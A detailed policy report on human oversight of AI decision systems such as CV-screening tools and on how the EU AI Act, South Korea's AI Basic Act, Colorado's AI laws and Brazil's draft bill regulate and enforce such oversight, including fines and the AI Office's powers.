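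The professionals did not follow either AI blindly, though. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. The advice still produced discrimination, because a recommendation that changes only a few choices in a hundred affects the overall result if it changes them in the same direction. The professionals' overrides partly followed their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant, so there was no reason for them to cancel out the bias.

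*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the centre's EU Policy Lab, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is a fair warning against relying on individual reviewers, but the experiment is weaker evidence against oversight in general, because the professionals were paid for choosing high performers, saw one pair at a time, and had no specific duty to look for discrimination. Someone comparing men's and women's selection rates over hundreds of choices would have been much more likely to find the bias.

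In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and worried that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) say that overseers often accept an AI's bias when it fits the organisation's norms and objectives. A recruiter with all the authority that Article 26 requires may therefore not use it if she thinks her manager would prefer she didn't.

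### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame for an accident, even one they had little control over, and so protects the technological system and the company behind it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, but Uber had given her a job that consisted mostly of watching a car drive correctly, which people are bad at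 doing for long periods.

The AI Act gives some protection against this, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee who acts as overseer. But it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter for missing an error among 400 files.

In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies do harm, because agencies can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the human reviewer when anyone complains.

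Wilson and colleagues make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop". They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when people use the phrase to make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. In engineering, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. A system that decides on loans usually has no such return path. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed, so a vendor can use the phrase for a person who receives a weekly email. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether there is any evidence for it.

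This is good advice for reading sales material, but bad labels don't prove that oversight fails. A label alone also doesn't satisfy Article 14, though compliance is hard to check. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that an employer assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could actually have overruled the system. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and has an interest in the subject, but the point seems right.

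### Proposals for better oversight

Most of these critics want to keep people involved but change what reviewers see, what their job is, or who checks them. The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence of the problem. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without assessing whether they worked.

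One remedy with experimental support is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or make them wait for it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs in 2021 and found that people relied less on wrong advice than when the advice simply came with an explanation. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A vendor that hides a CV's score until the recruiter has written down her own view may therefore improve oversight but lose customers.

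Explanations have a weaker record. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The article also mentions successes, such as British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

The researchers in the knee trial proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was most likely to mislead. Using a simulation, they estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 scans would have reduced misled readings by 41.7% while losing 3.2% of the AI's helpful corrections. Total errors would have fallen only from 290 to 265. The simulation assumed clinicians would read those scans exactly as they had without the AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation,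 found that hiding predictions helps when the human is better than the AI, but that showing all of them is preferable when the AI is better. A hospital would have to know whether its clinicians are better than the AI, and this may differ between specialists and trainees.

The overseer's job may matter as much as the screen. Faas and colleagues use four conditions that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue can undermine), and the intention to do the job properly. Checking hundreds of nearly identical files threatens the last two even if the employer provides the first two. Participants in the Faas workshops preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on answers that the AI was known to mark badly.

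For the call-centre company, this might mean spending the same 200 minutes reading the 40 applications nearest the cut-off for five minutes each, instead of all 400 for 30 seconds each. Reading only borderline cases would miss an excellent applicant whom the tool had placed near the bottom, so the recruiter should also read some files picked at random. Faas and colleagues studied what participants found useful and satisfying, not how many errors they caught, so an employer would still have to test the arrangement.

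It could do so by planting errors. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage, and screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted them. An employer could mix files with known mistakes into the recruiter's ordinary work to measure d directly, and files that the tool is known to have got right to measure f. Planting errors also makes them more common, which should help people stay alert.

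Small tests give imprecise results, however. If a recruiter catches 10 out of 25 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 60%. With 40 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. The employer must also make sure that no planted decision reaches a real applicant, and it can only plant errors that somebody has thought of. A tool's bias against women won't show up in a single file, so testing for it would require pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's gender. Still, an inspector would learn far more from such results than from a training certificate. The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight, which it currently doesn't do explicitly.

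Green and Johann Laux would rely more on institutions than on individual reviewers. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would then have to be open to public review and win democratic approval. Laux considers that overseers may themselves be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows safeguards from democratic theory, including limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These measures are slow, and would suit a benefits agency better than a call-centre company with one recruiter. But Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof about oversight from the people an agency harms to the agency itself.

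*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by 20 researchers including Laux, combines several of these ideas in a framework. The researchers judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person is present. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, be able to pick out the warning signs in it, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and an action that would address the problem must be available at the time.

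The framework also divides the work among at least three layers. In the call-centre example, a recruiter would correct individual files while the tool is running. An analyst at the vendor would compare results over weeks, and could discover that the tool shortlists women less often than men. A compliance officer would make sure somebody acts on the finding. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring case and found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template helps a company find such gaps on paper, but no one has yet shown that companies using it make fewer errors.

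### What error counts miss

If review raises errors from 20 to 41, as in the illustration, a company that cares only about accuracy should stop the review, but there are other reasons to have it. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, treats fairness as a matter of accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. It notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in the SCHUFA case and in a ruling on airline passenger data.

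An applicant rejected by software may feel treated as a data point, even if the decision is correct. A person who listens to her and gives reasons acknowledges that she is owed an answer. She can also hold that person to account by asking why a three-year career break counted against her and whether the same rule applied to everyone else. Many people would accept a slightly higher error rate in return for this, at least when the decision affects their job, home or freedom.

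A recruiter who approves a rejection in ten seconds does not show the applicant respect, because she has neither listened to the applicant nor given reasons. Pretending that a human made the decision may be more insulting than openly automating it. Applicants whom a reviewer wrongly rejects also deserve respect, and it would be hard to tell the 29 people in the illustration that they lost a correct decision for the sake of dignity.

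These values are therefore a stronger reason to give a proper hearing to people who want to contest a decision than to have a human quickly check every file. Unlike rereading the file, a hearing also lets the applicant give the reviewer information the tool didn't have, such as the reason for a career break or the level of a foreign degree. This gives the reviewer a better chance of reversing only the wrong decisions.

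## Laws that leave out or replace a layer: South Korea, Colorado and Brazil

South Korea's AI law has a tier of closely regulated systems and a duty of human oversight, but it bans no uses. Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The replacement mostly gives people rights after a decision has gone against them. Brazil's Senate has approved a bill with all three layers.

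### South Korea: duties without bans

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) states that the Act does not explicitly prohibit any use of AI, and none of the article headings in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation (2026) concerns prohibited uses. The call-centre company could therefore score the emotions of its staff in Seoul, which it may not do in the EU, unless another Korean law prevented it.

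*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes the Act as a compromise. Civil society groups wanted EU-style prohibitions. The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted a law quickly, so it combined support for the AI industry with regulation in a single bill that offered something to each side. The chairman of the legislature's judiciary committee said the bill should pass first and that amendments could deal with anything unfinished. Park was himself a participant in the process. He is a law professor who sits on the presidential AI council, and he advised the ministry against copying the EU and prefers separate rules for each sector.

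The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-impact AI", which a system must meet two tests to count as. First, it must be used in an area listed in Article 2 (translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). These areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, school assessment and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". Second, it must be capable of significantly affecting human life, safety or fundamental rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of the draft guidelines, explains that the second test depends on the system's context, including its positive effects and social acceptability. A Korean vendor can therefore argue that its hiring tool does more good than harm. In the EU, that argument would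 not take a listed use out of the high-risk tier.

A company that provides high-impact AI must have a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, measures to protect users, human oversight, and documents showing it has done all this. It only has to "endeavor" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the ministry can't fine it for failing to do so.

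The Act places these duties on "AI business operators", which either develop AI or use it to provide products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these two categories do not correspond to the EU's providers and deployers. According to Park, the ministry's guidelines treat an employer that buys a hiring tool as a "user". The vendor must protect users, so the law protects the call-centre company from the vendor but gives the job applicant hardly any protection. The company also has no duty to assign a competent overseer, as an EU deployer does. Instead, the vendor must provide for human involvement, regular checks and training, although it is not present when the recruiter uses the ranking.

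Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would make them less competitive. Both complaints could be partly right, since a small vendor may have to write plans that don't help applicants.

### Whether a human decision takes a system out of the Korean tier

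Park reports that the ministry's guideline of 22 January covers "fully automated hiring" and leaves out most uses that affect people's rights if a human is in the loop. The CV-screening tool would therefore fall outside the tier if a recruiter had to approve each rejection. The guideline is somewhat broader for loans, including certain reviews that AI "significantly" affects. The ministry adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026), so details may have changed.

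The ministry's reading spares ordinary employers a new set of duties and reduces overlap with existing laws. But under this reading, the duty of human oversight applies mainly where no human decides, and an employer can avoid the tier by adding a recruiter who clicks "confirm". The European Commission's draft guidelines reject this approach, and the experiment with HR and banking professionals suggests that leaving the choice to a human does not reliably protect against biased advice.

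Korean data protection law has a similar gap. Since 2024 it has let people refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or ask for an explanation. This gives some protection to a job applicant rejected by software alone, but neither law does much for an applicant if a recruiter glances at the software's ranking before rejecting them.

The ministry has said that few current uses qualify as high-impact apart from highly automated cars. But its decree excuses self-driving cars from some or all of the operator's duties if they comply with their own sector's law, which leaves very little in the tier for now. A court could take a broader view, because the guidelines do not bind judges and the Act itself does not say that hiring must be fully automated to count as high-impact. *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, from the employment law firm Littler, says the statute may cover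 CV screening and candidate ranking.

### Korea's compute threshold and its fines

The Act has separate rules for very large systems. They apply if training took at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, and the system uses state-of-the-art technology and could have broad, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then manage risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry.

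No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote. He cites estimates of 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so the track mainly concerns American companies. He also wants the ministry to reconsider the threshold, because it covers only training and models now gain much of their ability from computation while they are running.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) lists three violations that can be fined: failing to notify users about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying an order to correct or stop a violation. A vendor that neglects human oversight therefore risks a fine only if it ignores an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to correct the problem. In November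 2025 the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year for fines, during which it investigates only serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses.

The Act may still change. The presidential council has told the ministry to propose protecting "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide the duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. This would help job applicants, but the council's list of amendments does not mention the exclusion of systems with a human in the loop.

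### Colorado's first law and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. A consequential decision is one about a person's job, credit, housing, schooling, health care or similar opportunity. Developers (roughly what the EU calls providers) and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year, although many with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from these two requirements. The law contained no list of banned uses.

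Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses objected to its broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. xAI sued Colorado over the law on free-speech grounds.

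The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (National Law Review, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). It removed the duties that xAI had attacked. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but it cannot fully explain the change, because the campaign to weaken the law was already two years old. The new definitions closely follow a framework from the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026). Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement. His co-sponsor James Coleman called the new bill "reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats, *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

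### What "materially influences" means

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law does not cover clerical uses.

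A recruiter's final say therefore doesn't exempt the CV-screening tool from the law, though it largely would in Korea. It is less clear whether the law applies if she reads all 400 CVs in the tool's order and would have rejected a particular applicant anyway. The ranking did not change that result, but the definition also includes "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made", which suggests the law still applies. The attorney general may issue rules and examples to settle such cases.

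Whether Colorado's law covers a tool depends mainly on how a company uses it, whereas the EU relies on the provider's stated purpose. Colorado's law therefore covers some uses that the EU's lists appear to miss. For example, it covers a landlord's tool for rating would-be tenants if the tool materially influences who gets a lease.

The law's exclusions could also prove generous. It does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, although a recruiter can hardly notice what a summary omits. It also excludes a general chatbot if the chatbot's terms prohibit use in consequential decisions and no "person" markets or intends it for such decisions. When a recruiter pastes CVs into the chatbot, the law applies if she counts as a "person", because she intends it for that use. If the word means only the developer and its business partners, the chatbot remains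 excluded and the applicant has no rights under this law.

### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a woman in Denver applies to the call-centre company, which has 300 employees. She has seven years of experience, but the tool misreads a date and credits her with two. It also marks down career breaks, which lowers women's scores more often than men's. The tool ranks her 200th, and the recruiter rejects her.

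| Stage | 2024 law | 2026 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the company uses the tool | Risk-management programme and impact assessment | The vendor supplies instructions and known limitations |
| Before the decision | Notice to the applicant | Notice, which can be a link near the application form |
| After the rejection | Main reasons, including the tool's contribution | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the tool's role |
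| The wrong date | A chance to correct it | Instructions for correcting it, on request |
| Reconsideration | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| The effect on women | Reasonable care, yearly checks and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | No specific duty to check, but ordinary discrimination law applies |

The 2024 law already gave her notice, reasons, correction and an appeal. The new law keeps a version of these rights and removes most of the duties on systems. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* describes a similar change for employers, from requiring steps to prevent discrimination to concentrating on notice and disclosure.

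Her best chance under the new law is to have the date corrected and ask for a review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and know the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output". That is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. A reviewer who reads the CV itself should notice the seven years.

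She can't demand correction of the score, because the right covers factual data and not predictions. She may not get a review either. An employer with 20,000 applicants might argue that reviewing rejections is commercially unreasonable, though it could hardly claim that doing so is technically impossible. The protection could then be weakest at the employers that automate most. The attorney general must adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027, and those rules could limit that argument.

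The career-break penalty is harder for her to discover because her letter describes only her own case, not how other women did. If she finds evidence of discrimination, she can sue under existing state law. SB 26-189 requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and it voids contracts that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. Vendors with strong bargaining power therefore can't use contracts to pass their own liability to employers.

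### Brazil: all three layers, still a bill

Brazil's Senate approved bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill describes its banned uses as posing "excessive risk". It would prohibit AI systems:

- intended to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to exploit their vulnerabilities for this purpose;
- intended to predict crime or reoffending from people's personality, characteristics or past behaviour;
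- that make it possible to produce or spread child sexual abuse material;
- that public authorities use to give people universal social scores, if this affects their access to services illegitimately or disproportionately;
- in autonomous weapons;
- for live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions.

The rule on crime prediction is broader than the EU's. It omits the EU's word "solely" and expressly includes past criminal behaviour, so the police could not avoid it by adding old convictions to a ranking. The rule on live facial recognition is looser, because its exceptions include catching escaped defendants and carrying out arrest warrants. Emotion recognition is a high-risk use, so the call-centre company could score its staff's voices if it met the duties for that tier.

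The bill requires human supervision of high-risk systems. Its original 2023 version copied the abilities that Article 14 sets out for overseers almost unchanged. The Senate's version also gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to get an explanation, contest a decision and have a person review it. A rejected applicant in São Paulo would therefore have both kinds of protection that Colorado's first law offered.

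Park lists Brazil's bill as under review by the Chamber of Deputies. If the Chamber amends it, the Senate must consider it again, so the list of banned uses could still change. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have already passed general AI laws that combine prohibitions with risk levels, and Vietnam's took effect on 1 March 2026.

### Regulating systems or regulating decisions

Supporters of Colorado's first law wanted companies to find a biased tool before it rejected anyone. In the earlier example, the test found that the tool shortlisted 20% of men and 12% of 500 women. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 100 women instead of 60, so 40 women lost a place. If one in fifty of the 440 rejected women asks for a review, there will be about nine reviews, and only about one will be for a woman among those 40, unless they are more likely than the others to complain. Even a perfect reviewer can't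 help the rest, but correcting the tool would help all 40.

The opponents' argument is about cost. Suppose an impact assessment costs an employer $20,000 a year. That is 40 cents per applicant for an employer with 50,000 applicants, and $100 for one with 200. The employer with 200 might reasonably give up the tool, even if it is fairer than the hurried manager who would otherwise read the CVs. Rights over decisions cost little when few people use them, and they direct attention to results that somebody has a reason to think are wrong. A general assessment would probably never have found the Denver applicant's misread date.

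Colorado's two approaches can't yet be compared in practice, because the first law never took effect and the second has yet to start. An impact assessment can become a form that a consultant fills in, with no effect on the tool. Park's objection to general AI laws also has some merit here, since the same assessment may suit neither a hiring tool nor one used in a hospital.

But the rights in the new law help a rejected applicant only if she suspects a mistake and will spend time on a job she may no longer want. She can't sue a company for breaching the new duties themselves. Only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take less than half of one additional employee's time.

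The threat of a discrimination lawsuit might persuade companies to test their tools anyway. It could also discourage testing, since an employer that measures selection rates creates evidence that a claimant can use against it. The 2024 law dealt with this by presuming that a company had used reasonable care if it carried out the required checks. SB 26-189 has no such presumption, so a cautious lawyer may advise an employer not to test.

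Much of the dispute about cost is about who should do the testing. Having the vendor test the tool is closer to the EU's approach. A vendor with 100 customers could spend $20,000 on testing and add $200 to each customer's bill. The vendor's test would not show how the tool treats a particular employer's applicants, so large employers would still need to check their own results. A small employer could rely mainly on the vendor's figures and on reviews for people who request them, which would cost a fraction of what it might have spent under the 2024 law.

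## Enforcement: who checks, with what powers, and what has been done so far

Under the AI Act, the company that builds a system checks it first, and for most listed high-risk uses no one else checks it before it is sold. National authorities can inspect products afterwards, and the European Commission's AI Office directly supervises some large providers. By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or an order under Article 5, and the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect.

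### Checks before the sale

From December 2027, the vendor of the CV-screening tool will have to carry out its own conformity assessment. It must confirm that its quality-management system follows the Act, that its technical documentation shows a compliant product, and that it developed the tool and will monitor it as the documentation describes. The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE mark. No authority has to approve the declaration, but an inspector can later hold the vendor to it. If the vendor substantially modifies the tool, it must repeat the assessment.

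Self-assessment is common in product law, and a vendor knows its tool better than an outside assessor would. But the vendor also gains the most from a lenient reading of phrases such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Outside assessors mainly check regulated products and biometric systems. The body that certifies a medical scanner, for example, normally examines the AI inside it as well. Providers of biometric systems must use an outside body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications, so all of them must use one while neither exists. If the police or an immigration or asylum authority will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority does the outside assessment instead.

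The Act calls these outside assessors notified bodies. A national "notifying authority" approves them but does not assess AI systems itself, according to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess, although those companies pay their fees. There are too few notified bodies so far. The European Union's amending regulation therefore lets bodies that already certify products such as medical devices assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, if they apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

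Outside certification can fail too. Until 2010 the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland regularly audited its quality system. PIP hid the evidence before announced visits. A software company could similarly submit one version of a model and sell another, unless the assessor records which version it tested and somebody later compares it with the version on sale.

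Providers must register high-risk systems in the EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty for systems exempted from high-risk status under Article 6(3), but the Parliament and the Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley. Police and migration systems go into a section that the public can't see. Public bodies must also register their use of a system, but private employers don't have to. A job applicant can therefore look up whether a screening tool exists, but not whether a private employer used it on her.

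### National authorities after the sale

Once a product is on the market, the national market surveillance authority takes over. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can monitor systems remotely and obtain documentation, data sets and source code. The Act allows access to a high-risk system's source code only if the authority needs it to assess compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient.

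If an authority finds that the CV-screening tool breaks the rules, it can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it, generally within 15 working days, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports. If the vendor does not comply, the authority can restrict the tool and notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, authorities elsewhere must act against the tool too, so one capable authority can protect people in countries whose own authority does little.

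Marcelin reports that researchers worry the Act's mostly national enforcement could be uneven. Under the GDPR, the authority in a company's home country usually leads cross-border cases, so a slow authority there can delay the others. The AI Act has no such arrangement for national authorities, which makes it harder for a vendor to avoid enforcement by relying on one lenient regulator. But an applicant in a country without a working authority still has nowhere local to complain.

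The Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement. An authority must take them into account, but the Act doesn't entitle complainants to a decision. Under the GDPR, people can go to court if an authority ignores their complaint.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents about an AI system when they need them for their work. If 30 women complain to an equality body about the same tool, for example, the body can obtain the vendor's bias tests. If the documents do not settle the matter, it can ask for a technical test of the system. Since July 2026 it has had to request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must demand them from the company if necessary. All 27 member states had named their rights bodies by June, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries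 are implementing the Act. Many had not finished naming their market surveillance authorities.

### Which operators the AI Office reaches

The July 2026 amendments made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or by another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. A platform or search engine counts as very large if the EU has designated it as such for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

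National authorities keep oversight of some systems in the first group. These are AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office's exclusive power covers the providers of these systems. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group. The results can look odd:

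| Company | Main supervisor under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| A vendor whose CV-screening tool runs on another company's model | National authority |
| A model developer that sells its own CV-screening tool | AI Office |
| An unrelated employer that uses either tool | National authority |
| A social network with a built-in chatbot, if it is a designated platform | AI Office |
| A small nudifier app built on somebody else's open-weight model | National authority |

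If a model developer's hiring tool discriminates and an employer also supervises it badly, the AI Office has to examine the tool and a national authority has to examine how the employer used it. The same division would apply if a large developer sold the emotion-scoring tool to the call-centre company, even though Article 5 bans both the sale and the use.

The AI Office's power over general-purpose models is separate and older, and rests on other articles. It has its own procedure, set out in Commission rules that took effect on 10 August 2026 and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Those articles let the AI Office examine a model even if another company built the finished product, but doing so doesn't make the Office the product's supervisor.

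### How an AI Office case works

Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. These powers would apply, for example, if the Office suspected a chatbot on a large platform of producing intimate images of real people without adequate safeguards.

1. It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a formal decision, which the company must obey. Misleading answers can lead to a fine in either case.
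2. It can order the company to keep its data, give access to the system and explain how it works. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search isn't arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.
3. The company can offer commitments, such as better filters. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks them.
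4. Otherwise the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company can defend itself and see much of the file. If the AI Office still finds a breach, it issues a decision, which may include orders and a fine, and publishes the company's name.
5. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. If a company broke the rules, the Office can also charge it for the cost of the investigation.

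The power to enter premises is less useful when a developer's engineers and computers are in California, because an inspector in Dublin or Paris may find mostly lawyers and sales staff. The power to order access to the system matters more in such cases, and the AI Office needs people who know how to use that access.

### The fines in numbers

The Act has three levels of fine. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, the limits are €15 million or 3%. For giving an authority incorrect or misleading information, they are €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

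The 2026 amendments extended the lower figure to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the small-business category, but only for the second and third levels. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, omits this limit, which makes a large difference:

| Company | Banned practice | Most other duties | Misleading information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small firm, €10 million turnover | €700,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
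| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large firm, €2 billion turnover | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |

For a banned practice, the mid-cap could in theory be fined 35% of a year's turnover, and the other two 7%. An authority would be unlikely to impose that much in an ordinary case. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are ceilings and that the actual amount depends on factors such as the gravity of the breach, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated.

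The AI Office can also impose daily payments on a company that ignores its orders, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* sets out. The wording is clumsy, but it most naturally means that each day's payment is limited to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day. At that rate, the payments would reach the €60 million fine for an ordinary breach after 219 days and the €140 million fine for a banned practice after 511, so waiting out an investigation would be expensive even for a rich company.

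Each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies for breaking the bans, and how heavily. A police force that uses live facial recognition unlawfully might therefore be ordered to stop but not fined.

### Why the high-risk rules were postponed

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The law requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and harmonised standards were supposed to turn these phrases into tests companies could run. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations in charge, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Even a published standard creates the legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

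The regulation that postponed the duties cites delays in both the standards and the creation of national authorities. Without standards, the CV vendor would have to choose its own measure of accuracy, and might have to redo its tests if a later standard recommended a different one. A large vendor can pay lawyers and engineers to do the work twice, but a small one may leave the market. Inspectors in different countries might also reach different conclusions about the same tool. If companies can't be confident they are complying and half the countries can't yet enforce the law, it could benefit consultants more than the job applicants it is meant to protect.

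But standards are voluntary, and the vendor could check now, without waiting for them, whether its tool shortlists women at a much lower rate than men. If employers use the tool on 10,000 applicants a month, it will screen 160,000 applicants without the Act's safeguards during the 16-month delay. The exemption for systems already on the market also gives the vendor a reason to sell the tool before December 2027 and avoid significant changes afterwards. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in the meantime, but neither gives applicants the advance testing that the high-risk rules promise.

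The case for waiting is strongest for requirements that depend on measurement and for biometric systems that need outside assessors. It is weak for several of the employer's duties, because a company can assign a competent overseer, keep logs and tell applicants about the tool without any technical standard. Legislators could have let these duties start on time and postponed the rest. The Act also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards are late, though writing them would have taken time too.

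The new timetable does not ensure that the standards will be ready either. The Commission had proposed that the duties start after it confirmed that enough support was available, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council turned those deadlines into fixed start dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if the standards bodies are still late at the end of 2027, legislators will face the same choice again.

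### What authorities have done since August 2025

The EU AI Act's original bans began to apply in February 2025, and its rules on fines followed in August 2025. Most of the Act's inspection powers started only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists three enforcers for the bans and transparency rules: national authorities, the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions.

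No fine, corrective order or formal investigation under Article 5 appears to have become public since then, though an authority could be working on a case in private. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September and calls this the first enforcement action under the new powers. The requests concerned safety, security and copyright duties for general-purpose models, so even if the report is right, it isn't evidence that anyone is enforcing the bans.

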